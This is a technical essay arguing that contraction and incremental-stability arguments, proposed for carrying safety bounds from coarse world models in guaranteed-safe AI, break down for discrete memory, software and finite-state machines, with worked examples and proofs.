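# Why contraction arguments fail in discrete, symbolic and software environments

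## What a contraction argument promises, and where a safety case uses it

A contraction argument is a way of proving that small differences between two runs of a system die out over time. Control engineers use it to show that a robot or an electrical circuit will behave almost as its mathematical model predicts, even though the model leaves out much of the detail. If the system damps every small deviation, those caused by the missing detail cannot accumulate. A safety bound proved for the model then also holds for the real system, with a small allowance for error.

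Contraction arguments interest AI safety researchers who want to prove what an AI system will do in the world, because every model of the world is coarse. The argument was developed for continuous quantities such as temperature, speed and voltage. We need its exact form to judge how much of it still holds inside a computer, where one changed bit can alter the whole outcome.

### Distance, contraction and incremental stability

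The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next. For a thrown ball, this is its position and velocity, and for a computer, it is the contents of memory. A metric is a rule that gives the distance between any two states. The distance must be zero exactly when the states are equal, it must be the same in both directions, and a detour through a third state must never be shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). If the state is a temperature, the difference in degrees is a metric.

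A function is Lipschitz if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and the smallest such multiple is its Lipschitz constant. A contraction is a map from states to states whose Lipschitz constant is below 1, so it brings any two states closer together. Stefan Banach proved in 1922 that applying such a map repeatedly leads from every starting point to the same fixed point, a state the map leaves unchanged. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (Davydov and Bullo, 2024) traces the field back to him. In the 1990s, Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine extended the idea to nonlinear systems, using a measure of distance that may vary from place to place, and coined the term "contraction analysis".

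Take a water tank that loses half its excess heat to its surroundings every hour, while a heater adds some back. Let x(t) be the tank's temperature above the surroundings after t hours, and u(t) the heating in the next hour, both in degrees. Then

x(t+1) = ½x(t) + u(t).

Suppose two such tanks get the same heating but start 0.01 degrees apart. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the heating and shows that the difference halves every hour. After ten hours it is 0.01/1024, which is below 0.00001. Now suppose the tanks start at the same temperature, but one heater adds e degrees too much every hour. The temperature error is e after one hour, then e + ½e, then e + ½e + ¼e, and so on. It approaches 2e but never exceeds it, however long the heater fault lasts.

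Both facts fit in one inequality. If the next state depends on the present state with contraction factor ρ, and on the input with Lipschitz constant ℓ, then any two runs x and y satisfy

distance at time t ≤ ρᵗ × (distance at time 0) + ℓ(1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ) × (largest input difference so far).

The first term is what remains of the initial difference, which decays, and the second is the effect of unequal inputs, which stays bounded. Such a system is incrementally stable, meaning that two runs given the same inputs converge whatever their starting states, and they stay close when their inputs are close. The factor ℓ/(1 − ρ) bounds the system's gain, the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. For the tank, with ρ = ½ and ℓ = 1, the gain is 2.

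Incremental stability is slightly more permissive than contraction because it lets two runs drift apart for a while before they converge. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, compared the two notions for discrete-time systems without the input term. In the exponential form of their definition, the distance after k steps is at most κλ⁻ᵏ times the initial distance, with λ above 1 and κ at least 1, so a κ of 5 would let the distance grow up to fivefold at the start. They proved that this form is equivalent to Lohmiller and Slotine's contraction, provided that the states are vectors of real numbers and the rule of motion has continuous derivatives. Physical models often meet these conditions, but a program's branch instructions do not.

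This does not hold for every physical system either. If the tank is perfectly insulated, the equation becomes x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). The initial error of 0.01 then never shrinks, and the heater's error adds up to 1,000e after a thousand hours. Davydov and Bullo make the general point that a system that conserves some quantity cannot contract, because its runs always keep some trace of where they began. If the state doubled every hour instead of halving, an error of 0.01 would exceed 10 degrees after ten hours.

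### Feedback and the small-gain condition

So far the heating has followed a fixed schedule. Most systems of interest have a controller that reads the state and reacts to it, so an error in the state causes an error in the input. In the 1960s, George Zames worked out a condition under which such a loop stays stable. His small-gain condition requires the gains around the loop to multiply to less than 1, so that a disturbance dies out as it circulates.

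Suppose the tank's gain is 2 and the controller's is 0.3, meaning that the controller changes the heating by at most 0.3 degrees for each degree of change in its reading. The product of the gains is 0.6. A steady disturbance of size e first pushes the temperature off by up to 2e. The controller's reaction adds up to 0.6 times that initial error, its next reaction adds up to 0.36 times the initial error, and so on, so the total stays below 5e. With a controller gain of 0.6, the product is 1.2, and if the controller heats more when the tank is hotter, the error grows by a tenth every hour.

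The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It depends only on the size of the reaction, not its direction, so it also rules out a controller that cools the tank in proportion to its heat with a gain of 0.6, although that loop settles quickly. But the condition scales to networks of many parts. In the version Davydov and Bullo give, each part must contract by itself, and the influences between parts, taken together, must be weak enough for the whole to contract.

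An ordinary thermostat already falls outside this. It turns the heater fully on below a threshold and off above it, so two readings a hair's breadth apart can produce heating that differs by several degrees. Its response has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the product of gains has no finite value to compare with 1. (Small-gain theorems for discrete systems do exist, but they measure disturbances differently.)

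### Guaranteed safe AI

The proposal that applies these ideas to AI is called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it. A safety specification states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The strongest certificate is a formal proof covering all inputs. Others give an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation. The paper argues that testing alone provides nothing comparable, because testers can miss an input that causes a violation.

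Because the guarantee holds relative to the world model, its value depends on what that model covers. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model cover every future effect relevant to the specification, even if it is otherwise incomplete. Where feasible, it should also err on the side of allowing too much. For example, where people are involved, the model can specify a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then check the specification for each. On their scale of rigour, the highest-ranked models of physical phenomena are sound abstractions of physical law, which are coarse models that allow at least every behaviour of the detailed system.

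One objection is that the world is too chaotic for any feasible model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Second, an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would prove that accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The third answer seems right. The second is weaker than it looks, because an agent can succeed by correcting its mistakes without predicting far ahead, whereas a verifier has to bound everything that could happen.

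The first answer gives a guarantee that weakens as the run gets longer, and their own illustration lets us calculate by how much. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in ten thousand and a run of ten thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%. The calculation assumes that any wrong step loses the whole guarantee. In a system that contracts, the guarantee can be much stronger, because a small error at one step has only a small effect, which fades over later steps.

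### Carrying a bound from a coarse model to the real system

Suppose the tank is unsafe at 10 degrees above its surroundings. The world model is the equation above, with z for the modelled temperature: z(t+1) = ½z(t) + u(t). Sunlight, draughts and sediment also affect the real tank, but the model omits them. Call their combined effect w(t), and suppose it has been measured at no more than 0.4 degrees in any hour. The real temperature then follows x(t+1) = ½x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

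Under the same heating schedule, the gap between the real tank and the model after each hour is at most half the previous gap plus 0.4 degrees, so a gap that starts at zero never exceeds 0.8. If a verifier proves that z never exceeds 9 degrees, the real tank never exceeds 9.8 and is safe, even though sunlight was not part of the proof. Misreading the starting temperature by 0.01 degrees does not change these bounds. The margin is the difference between the proved 9 and the dangerous 10, and the argument works as long as the margin exceeds the gain times the size of the unmodelled effect.

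If the heating comes from the feedback controller with gain 0.3 rather than from a schedule, the possible gap rises from 0.8 to 2 degrees. The verifier then needs a wider margin and must prove a limit of 8 instead of 9. Past the small-gain limit, the worst-case gap is unbounded, so no margin can cover it.

The result holds for all time and for the worst possible sequence of disturbances within the limit, including one that an adversary has picked. However, contraction keeps small errors small but does not determine whether they were small to begin with, so the figure of 0.4 has to come from measurement or physics. The result does not cover disturbances outside the limit, such as a burst pipe.

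Practitioners use richer versions of the same calculation. Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, bound the eventual error of a system that chases a moving target. The bound is proportional to the target's speed and inversely proportional to the square of the contraction rate, so doubling the rate cuts the bound to a quarter. They also use contraction to compute the region that a robot arm can reach, and get much tighter regions than existing techniques do.

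### A metric, shrinkage, and a link to harm

The tank makes the argument look like one step, but it relies on three separate facts, and each can fail while the others hold.

A contraction argument needs a metric on the states that covers the unmodelled detail as well as what the model includes. The subtraction above relied on the triangle inequality, which lets us add the error left over from the last hour to the new error from sunlight. Without a common scale for the two errors, "half the old gap plus 0.4" has no meaning.

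Next, the dynamics have to shrink distances in that metric. Whether they do depends on the metric. Consider a system with two quantities, where x(t+1) = ½x(t) + 10y(t) and y(t+1) = ½y(t). If two runs have the same x and differ by 1 in y, one step later they differ by 10 in x and ½ in y, so the plain sum of the two differences rises from 1 to 10.5. If each unit of y counts as 40, the gap instead falls from 40 to 30. In this weighted metric every difference shrinks by at least a quarter at each step. Davydov and Bullo call the search for a suitable metric the typical challenge of the subject, and some software looks for one numerically. They also note that many systems contract only in part of their range, and that the guarantee then covers only runs that provably stay in that part.

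A safety case can only use a metric in which states close to a safe state are also safe, at least within the margin. The tank meets this condition because harm begins at a threshold and every temperature up to 9.8 is harmless. If a faulty relay cut the power whenever the third decimal of the temperature was odd, the tank would contract as well as before and the error bound of 0.8 degrees would still be true, but we could no longer use it to predict whether the power would stay on. Re-weighting would not help, because any metric in which a thousandth of a degree counts as a large distance makes the sunlight's 0.4 degrees enormous.

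For most machinery, the link between distance and harm is so obvious that engineers rarely mention it. The harm done by a stress, speed, dose or voltage depends on its amount. Engineers need to make the link explicit when the system's state is a file, a password or a line of code.

### From control systems to cybersecurity at ARIA

The largest public test of guaranteed safe AI has recently moved from the first sort of system to the second. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), aimed at controlling cyber-physical systems, in which software acts on physical or operational processes. The suggested demonstrations included balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains and steering the radio beams of a 5G network. Dalrymple wanted guarantees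 that hold across an infinite family of starting conditions. Contraction is good at this, since one checked run stands for every run that begins near it. Dalrymple listed "contraction metrics" among eight useful kinds of proof certificate, and one of his criteria for an early application was that it be predictable in principle, "not swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions".

Several of the other certificates on that list, though, are logical proofs that don't involve distance, so contraction was never the programme's foundation. In the physical applications, a proof could still be useful even if the model was slightly wrong.

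According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page (2024), the programme set aside an initial £5.4 million that year to gather requirements and data for "relevant cyber-physical domains". Its change of course became public in November 2025. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the director said the toolkit would extend to verifying software and hardware, and would no longer narrowly target "cyber-physical system control". His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now make over the open internet. He gave two reasons for the wider scope. AI was likely to change society sooner than he had expected, so the programme had to make a difference sooner, and feedback loops are much faster in information technology. He also wanted a toolkit that would let people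 closely oversee AI systems as these take on longer and more complex research tasks by themselves, and that the AI systems could extend.

The second version of the thesis followed in May 2026, under a new director. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that "our initial focus is cybersecurity", citing the urgency created by AI's growing offensive skills and an unusual chance to extend what formal proof can do. Work on physical control is planned for later, as the tools mature. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, let the existing projects finish, and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Teams applying to its open call must build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of the key security properties, and a separate team of attackers then tests the software.

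The new thesis lists several kinds of certificate but no longer includes contraction metrics. The omission isn't necessarily a judgement against them, since the list is only illustrative and ARIA nowhere gives the failure of contraction as a reason for the move. Ammann treats discrete software as the starting point, with continuous and physical systems as harder problems to tackle later. This order is natural for logical proofs because a program has exact rules, unlike a physical system such as a draughty tank.

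But a proof about a firewall is also relative to a model. ARIA asks for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and the model leaves out the processor, the memory chips, the compiler and other things the firewall depends on. An engineer whose model of the tank misses an effect of 0.4 degrees can cover it with a margin of one degree. It is not obvious what margin would cover one unmodelled bit in a firewall, or what its units would be.

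## Proofs that a finite machine which contracts must forget

The obvious unit for measuring one unmodelled bit in a firewall is the bit itself. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ, so two memories that differ in a single bit are 1 apart. It is a proper metric and covers every detail in a computer's memory, including those the model omits. The calculation for the water tank would carry over unchanged to any program that contracted in this metric, but a short proof shows that only useless programs do.

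### Distances that come in whole numbers

Let f be the map that takes the n bits in memory to the n bits one step later, and suppose that f contracts Hamming distance by some factor ρ below 1. Two strings that differ in one bit are 1 apart, so their images are at most ρ apart. Hamming distances are whole numbers, so the images must be identical. Flipping at most n bits, one at a time, turns any string into any other, and no flip changes the image, so f is constant. After one step, the memory's contents no longer depend on what was there before.

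(The proof assumes that the next state is fully determined. A map with random steps can contract on average without being constant.)

The same proof works for any distance that comes in whole numbers, provided that steps of size 1 link all the states. The ordinary difference |x − y| between integers is one example. Halving a real number is a contraction with factor ½, but a computer that halves an integer and rounds down sends 1 to 0 and 2 to 1, which leaves them as far apart as before. A contraction has to shrink the distance between every pair, so halving with rounding isn't one, even though it roughly halves the distance between numbers that are far apart, such as 1,000 and 2,000.

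Yet integer halving does forget where it started, since eight halvings take every number from 0 to 255 to 0. So |x − y| may be the wrong metric for this map, as the plain sum was for the earlier system with two quantities. To rule out a contraction argument for a given machine, we have to consider every possible metric.

### Contraction in any metric

A map f on a finite set contracts in some metric exactly when there is a number k such that applying f k times takes every state to the same state.

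Suppose first that f contracts with factor ρ in some metric. A finite set has finitely many distances, so there is a smallest positive distance s and a largest distance L. After k steps, any two states are at most ρᵏL apart. Once ρᵏL is less than s, every distance must be 0, so all the states have merged. If ρ is ½ and L is a thousand times s, this takes at most ten steps.

For the other direction, suppose that some iterate of f is constant, and build a metric as follows. For two different states x and y, let m be the number of steps until they merge, and let their distance be 2ᵐ. The distance from a state to itself is 0. We need to check two things:

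- The triangle inequality holds. If x merges with z after a steps, and z merges with y after b steps, then all three are together after the larger of a and b, because states that have merged stay merged. The distance from x to y is therefore at most the larger of the other two distances, and so at most their sum.
- The map contracts. If x and y merge after m steps, their images merge after m − 1. The distance falls from 2ᵐ to 2ᵐ⁻¹ or, if m was 1, to zero. Either way it at least halves.

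Integer halving on the numbers 0 to 255 therefore does contract in this merging-time metric, with factor ½. But the distances don't match how close the numbers are in the ordinary sense. 254 and 255 merge after one step, so they are 2 apart, while 127 and 128 merge only after eight steps, so they are 256 apart, the same distance as 0 and 255. The contraction factor also carries little information, since defining the distance as 1,000ᵐ would have given the same machine a factor of 1/1,000.

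Czesław Bessaga proved a more general version in 1959 that also covers infinite sets, as Cobzaş (2015) reports in *Fixed points and completeness in metric and in generalized metric spaces*. If no iterate of a map has more than one fixed point, then for every factor between 0 and 1 there is a metric in which the map contracts by that factor. On a finite set, this condition holds exactly when some iterate is constant. Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2017), in *A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness*, point out that Bessaga's metric may be unrelated to the distance the analyst cares about. They prove a stronger theorem whose metric bounds how long the map takes to get close to its fixed point in the original distance, but their theorem also requires the map to converge to a single fixed point from every starting point.

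If a finite machine's map contracts, some iterate of the map is constant. A machine that keeps one bit has no constant iterate, because two states that differ only in that bit never merge. Its map therefore does not contract in any metric.

A designer might try to ignore the bit by setting the distance between two states to 0 when they differ only in that bit. This distance is no longer a metric. Contraction then requires states at distance 0 to remain at distance 0 after each step, so nothing else in the machine can ever depend on the bit. This amounts to noninterference, the formal version of isolation. A designer who can prove noninterference doesn't need contraction to deal with that bit.

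A theorem by François Robert partly answers the question of which part of a machine does the remembering, for networks of components that each take finitely many values. An arrow runs from one component to another if the first can affect the next value of the second. If the arrows form no loop, the network reaches a single fixed point from every start, in at most as many steps as it has components. This is because the components can be numbered so that every arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one. Component 1 depends on nothing, so it settles after one step. Component 2 depends at most on component 1, so it settles within two steps, and so on. *Robert's theorem and graphs on complete lattices* (Gadouleau, 2023) generalises the theorem and gives a second proof by contraction, using a metric in which distances halve at each step.

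Memory therefore needs feedback. Gadouleau also shows that if removing k two-valued components would break every loop, the network has at most 2ᵏ fixed points, so it can hold at most k bits steadily. For example, if two components copy each other, both at 0 is a fixed point and so is both at 1, so this one loop can hold one bit. But a loop does not guarantee memory. If A's next value is 1 only when A and B are both 1, and B's next value is always 0, then A feeds back into itself, yet both are at 0 within two steps.

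### The one-bit latch

So far the machine has run without input. Most computers receive inputs, such as keystrokes, packets and sensor readings, and such a machine has to contract under each of them.

The simplest machine with a memory is a one-bit latch. Its state is 0 or 1, and it accepts three inputs. "Set" makes the state 1, "reset" makes it 0, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. If two latches start in different states and get the same inputs, the first set or reset puts them in the same state, which is the strongest possible contraction. Hold leaves the distance between them unchanged in every metric, so if the input is always hold, the latches never agree.

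Errors in the input persist in the same way. Suppose two latches start at 0, and one receives a single "set" where the other receives "hold". If every later input is "hold", that one wrong input makes the state wrong at every later step. The perfectly insulated tank also kept its errors in full, but an engineer can make the tank contract by letting some heat leak out. A similar leak would defeat the purpose of a latch, which is to keep its state.

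Each bit of a saved file is such a latch. Writing a 1 is "set", writing a 0 is "reset", and everything else the computer does is "hold". A one-megabyte file has eight million bits, and its owner expects them all to be unchanged in a year. A file that a safety model omits can therefore affect the system after any delay, as strongly as it would have at first. A proof by contraction could still work if the environment guaranteed a set or reset at least once in every hundred steps, because then no difference in the latch would last longer than that. Some systems have such a guarantee, such as a machine that someone wipes and reinstalls every night, but it doesn't help with data the owner wants to keep.

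The general result extends to machines with inputs. Perles, Rabin and Shamir (1963), in *The Theory of Definite Automata*, called a machine definite if its action depends only on the last k inputs, for some fixed k. A finite-state machine is definite exactly when there is a single metric in which it contracts under every input.

If every input shrinks distances by at least the factor ρ, then any k inputs merge all the states once ρᵏL is below s, so the state depends only on those k inputs. Conversely, suppose the machine is definite. For any two states, let m be the length of the longest input sequence that keeps them apart, and let their distance be 2ᵐ, as before. After any next input, the longest remaining sequence has length at most m − 1.

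A definite machine with n states also forgets its starting state within n − 1 inputs. For each i, two states belong to the same group if every sequence of i inputs merges them. The states start in n separate groups, and each time i goes up by one, either at least two groups join or the grouping has stopped changing for good. In a definite machine all the states eventually merge, so only one group is left by i = n − 1.

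For a large memory, this limit is too high to be useful in practice. A computer with only 64 bits of memory has 2⁶⁴ states, or about 18 billion billion. A machine that contracts can also be useful while its memory lasts. A security camera that records over its footage after thirty days is definite in this sense, at least with respect to its stored footage. It contracts in the merging-time metric, although in Hamming distance a flipped bit in yesterday's footage still counts as a difference until the camera overwrites it. The proofs allow machines like this, but they rule out a contracting machine that keeps information indefinitely.

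### Judging a machine by its outputs

The results above concern the machine's internal state, but an outside observer sees only its outputs, and two different states might produce the same outputs from then on. In *Stability of Deterministic Finite State Machines*, Tarraf, Dahleh and Megretski (2005) studied stability in terms of outputs. They wanted to approximate more complicated systems with finite-state machines, with guaranteed error bounds, which is close to what a safety case needs from a coarse model.

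They count two symbols as 0 apart if they are equal and 1 apart otherwise. In their definition, a machine is incrementally stable if, for any two runs,

(number of steps at which the outputs differ) ≤ C + γ × (number of steps at which the inputs differ),

where C and γ are constants. Their main theorem is that this property is equivalent to forgetting the initial state under every input, meaning that two runs with the same inputs eventually give the same outputs for good. Both properties also include finite gain, which for these machines means only that the output settles at zero when the input stays at zero.

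A machine that contracts must forget, because two runs with the same inputs can differ in their outputs at most C times. For the converse, suppose that no constants C and γ work. Then a finite number of input differences can lead to endless output differences. The two runs keep disagreeing after their inputs agree, so two runs started from the states reached at that point show that the machine does not forget. The latch fails both tests because "hold" can preserve a difference forever.

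Tarraf and colleagues test a machine with a linear program, which searches for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. The test assigns each pair of states p and q a number V(p, q) that is zero or more and limits how many more times their outputs can differ. Under every input, V must not increase from one pair to the next, and it must fall by at least 1 if the outputs of p and q differ. If such numbers exist and the gain is finite, the machine is stable. For a latch whose output is its state, "hold" takes the pair (0, 1) back to itself, so V(0, 1) would have to be at most V(0, 1) − 1, which is impossible.

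Their three-state counterexample shows that finite gain alone is not enough. States q₁ and q₂ give the output 0, and q₃ gives the output 1. Input 0 leaves q₁ and q₂ where they are and takes q₃ to q₂, so the output settles at zero when the input does. Input 1 takes q₁ to q₃, q₃ to q₂, and q₂ back to q₁. Under a constant input of 1, the outputs are then

- from q₁: 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, …
- from q₃: 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, …

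The second sequence is always one step ahead of the first. The machine goes round a cycle of three states, so its position at any given time always depends on where it started.

The number of unknowns in the test grows quickly with memory. A machine with n states needs n² unknowns, which is about a million for ten bits of memory and about 18 billion billion for 32 bits. Tarraf and colleagues doubt that the test is practical for many machines of interest. A later paper, *A Framework for Robust Stability of Systems Over Finite Alphabets* (2008), gives a faster algorithm based on shortest paths through a network, but the number of states it must handle still doubles with every added bit.

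The 2005 definition of forgetting needs one correction, because it requires a single deadline after which the outputs agree under all inputs, and incremental stability does not guarantee one. Consider a machine with states A and B, which both give the output 0 and stay put while the input is 0. On input 1, A stays put but B moves to a third state, which gives the output 1 and then leads to A whatever the next input is. The outputs of any two runs differ only a couple of times in all, so the machine is incrementally stable. But the first 1 can arrive after any number of steps, and runs that started in A and B then give different outputs, so no single deadline works for all inputs. The equivalence does hold under the definition in *Input/Output Stability of Systems Over Finite Alphabets* (Tarraf, Megretski and Dahleh, 2006), which has no common deadline and counts a machine as failing to forget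 only if, for some input, the disagreements keep recurring.

For a safety case, the example matters more than the repair. The machine with states A and B passes the linear-programming test, although it can keep a bit hidden for as long as the input is 0 and then act on it once. Counting disagreements is reasonable if each one does little harm, but incremental stability in this sense offers no protection if the single output of 1 deletes a database.

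### Neural networks that contract

Recurrent neural networks, which update an internal state with every new input, are a useful test of these results because their states are real numbers. Contraction can keep bringing two such states closer forever without merging them, so a trace of the distant past could in principle survive.

In practice, the trace left by old inputs becomes useless. In *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, Hammer and Tiño (2003) proved that a recurrent network with small enough weights has a contractive transition function. They also proved that a machine which looks only at a fixed number of recent inputs can approximate such a network as closely as desired, however long the input. Conversely, contractive networks can simulate every such machine. Training usually starts from small weights, so new networks begin with a bias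 towards short memory. Hammer and Tiño see this bias as a benefit because they could prove guarantees about how well contractive networks generalise from examples, and these guarantees do not hold for recurrent networks in general.

*Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (Paaßen, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) gives a task that contractive networks cannot do. The network reads a string of a's and b's and should output 1 if the string is an a followed only by b's, and 0 otherwise. A small finite-state machine can do this, since it needs to remember only whether the first letter was an a and whether another a has appeared since. The strings abbb…b and bbbb…b require different outputs, but after the first letter the network receives the same inputs for both, so its two states approach the same fixed point. With a contraction factor of 0.9, a difference of 1 between the states shrinks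 to less than 0.00003 after a hundred b's. If the network's output depends continuously on its state, the two outputs also approach each other, and once they are less than 1 apart, they can't be 1 for one string and 0 for the other.

The theorem holds only when strings can be of unlimited length. For any fixed maximum length, a contractive network can in principle do the task, if its output is sensitive enough to very small differences. To handle strings of any length, Paaßen and colleagues added an external memory, with a classifier that uses the network's state to determine when to store a copy of it or replace it with a stored one. They proved that the combined system can do everything a finite-state machine can and more. They also acknowledge that the initial state no longer washes out over time, as it would under contraction, because the network can now recall it.

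Engineers sometimes want a system to forget its initial state. *BoBDeLaN* (2026) describes a robot controller with a recurrent network that infers its present context from recent measurements. The network's starting values are arbitrary, so the sooner their effect disappears, the better. The paper distinguishes this property from sensitivity to measurement errors, which needs its own bound because forgetting the initial state does not limit it by itself.

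### A contracting tank with a digital display

The proofs so far treat the whole system as either discrete or continuous. Many systems combine a physical process that contracts with a computer that reads it. We might hope that the physical part would make the digital part converge too.

An example from the 2006 paper by Tarraf and colleagues shows that it need not. Their physical system follows the same equation as our water tank, x(t+1) = ½x(t) + u(t), so we can use tanks to describe it. A digital thermometer rounds the temperature to a multiple of 4. It displays 0 from −2 up to but not including 2, and 4 from 2 up to but not including 6. Constant heating of u = 1 brings every starting temperature towards 2 degrees. One tank starts at 0 and another at 4.

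| Hours | Cooler tank | Its display | Warmer tank | Its display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 0 | 2.002 | 4 |

The temperatures converge as before, but the cooler tank never quite reaches 2 and the warmer one never drops below it, so the displays show 0 and 4 forever. Tarraf and colleagues conclude that we cannot expect to approximate such a system arbitrarily closely with a model that responds to every input in nearly the same way. The model would also have to estimate the starting state.

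The example depends on the tanks approaching a temperature exactly on the threshold. If the heating stopped for an hour, both displays would soon show 0. A real tank's temperature would also fluctuate a little, so the displays would flicker rather than disagree permanently. The disagreement would also end in a simulation using standard double-precision arithmetic, because rounding brings the cooler tank's temperature up to exactly 2 at the 54th step.

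If a latch follows the thermometer, however, even a brief disagreement between readings can have a lasting effect. Suppose that a display of 4 sets an alarm flag, which stays set until an operator clears it. Two tanks at 1.999 and 2.001 degrees differ negligibly in temperature, but only one sets off the alarm. Even if both tanks reach the same temperature a minute later, their alarm states still differ until the operator clears the flag.

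### How hardware keeps a bit

A computer stores a bit as a voltage or charge, which heat and electrical noise constantly disturb. The bit survives because the circuit keeps pushing that voltage or charge back to its correct value. This is also a contraction, but it operates separately around each of the two stored values.

A simple formula shows how. Let v be a voltage, scaled so that 0 stands for a stored 0 and 1 for a stored 1, and let the circuit change it at each step to

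v(t+1) = 3v(t)² − 2v(t)³.

Both 0 and 1 are fixed points. If noise raises a stored 0 to 0.1, the next values are 0.028, 0.0023 and 0.00002, so the error soon disappears. A stored 1 that drops to 0.9 recovers in the same way. The map contracts distances between voltages in the range from 0 to about 0.21, and between voltages in the range from about 0.79 to 1. The method used for the tank works within each of these ranges. Noise of up to 0.09 in either direction at every step never moves a stored 0 above 0.21 or a stored 1 below 0.79.

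Between the two ranges, the map must push nearby voltages apart. Two voltages of 0.49 and 0.51 start 0.02 apart and are 0.03 apart one step later. The gap keeps growing until one voltage is near 0 and the other near 1. Any smooth circuit that stores a bit must do this, because it takes 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, so its average slope between them is exactly 1. If the slope is below 1 near both ends, it must be above 1 somewhere in the middle. A different metric would not make the map a contraction, because 0 and 1 are both fixed points and stay the same distance apart in any metric.

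Engineers call the set of starting points that lead to a particular fixed point its basin. *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) shows that this method of storage suits discrete values particularly well. For a value to survive every disturbance up to some fixed size, it needs a ball of that radius that doesn't overlap the ball of any other value. A space of finitely many dimensions has room for a separate ball for each of a finite number of values, but not for every value in a continuous range. A memory for discrete values can therefore correct small disturbances exactly, while a memory for continuous quantities will always have some error.

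Zhang and Xu tested this on a simulated machine with eight states, adding noise to its internal representation at every step. Without correction, the error in its state was 0.670. Moving the representation to the nearest valid state after each step reduced the error to 0.187. The remaining errors must come from noise large enough to push the machine into the wrong basin, since correction inside the right basin is exact. In a separate experiment with a continuous memory, shrinking everything towards a single point removed noise but also eroded the stored value, and the error rose from 0.108 to 0.574.

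Neural networks can develop a similar arrangement through training. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports that networks that learned simple string-recognition tasks with noise in their activations developed separate clusters of internal states. These clusters behaved like the states of a finite-state machine, although the networks were not required to use discrete values.

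Contraction within each basin lets a programmer ignore voltages and think in bits. It guarantees how the physical layer behaves as long as disturbances stay within a limit. A larger disturbance, such as a high-energy particle striking the memory cell, pushes the voltage into the other basin. The circuit then pulls the voltage towards the wrong value and protects that value from noise as reliably as it protected the right one.

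## Distances on bits, text and code, and what they fail to measure

When a memory cell settles on the wrong value, the damage depends on what the software does with that bit. We could still bound the damage if we had a distance between memory contents that was small only when the contents had similar consequences. In 1988, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that no such distance exists.

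### Dijkstra's claim and his proof

In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, Dijkstra contrasted computers with more familiar devices, where small changes have small effects. Pressing a pencil slightly harder makes the line slightly thicker. We can therefore test a hammer on the smallest and largest nails and trust it with the sizes in between. We can't trust a program in this way, because changing a single bit can have drastic consequences. He concluded that computing has "no meaningful metric in which 'small' changes and 'small' effects go hand in hand", and never will.

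*Why "heavy-weight" bits are unavoidable* (Dijkstra, 1992) sketches a proof of this claim. It considers a memory of n bits, treats one flipped bit as the smallest possible change, and assigns a value to each possible content of the memory. If each flip changed the value by at most 1, then by the triangle inequality no two values could differ by more than n, since at most n flips turn any content into any other. But n bits can store every number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, a range wider than n when n > 1, so in that encoding some flips must change the value by more than 1.

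Small steps are possible if we let the value be the number of 1s in memory, since flipping one bit then changes the value by only 1. But 32 bits can then represent only the values from 0 to 32, while ordinary binary covers 0 to 4,294,967,295. Counting up to 4,294,967,295 this way takes that many bits, or about 537 megabytes instead of 4 bytes. Dijkstra explained that by "never" he meant for as long as people refuse to use exponentially more memory.

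However we assign the numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295 to the 32-bit strings, flipping a single bit will sometimes change the number by more than 134 million. This is because at most 32 flips lead from the string for the lowest number to the string for the highest, so at least one of them must cover at least 1/32 of the range. Engineers sometimes use a Gray code, in which consecutive numbers always differ in a single bit, but flipping a single bit can still change the number by a large amount. In the standard Gray code, flipping the top bit turns 0 into 4,294,967,295.

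### The missing premise

The proof has a gap, because bounding the distance between values does not limit how many values there are. Dijkstra asks only that the metric give each value a distance of 0 from itself, be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality. Hamming distance meets these conditions, and flipping one bit moves a string by exactly 1. No two 32-bit strings are more than 32 apart, as the proof requires, yet Hamming distance still separates all 4,294,967,296 of them.

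The conclusion follows only if the values are magnitudes, arranged along a line like prices or temperatures. A line has room for only two whole numbers exactly 16 away from a given one, while a 32-bit string has 601,080,390 others at Hamming distance 16. So Dijkstra proved that compact storage of magnitudes rules out small steps, which leaves open whether names, permissions or commands have a meaningful metric.

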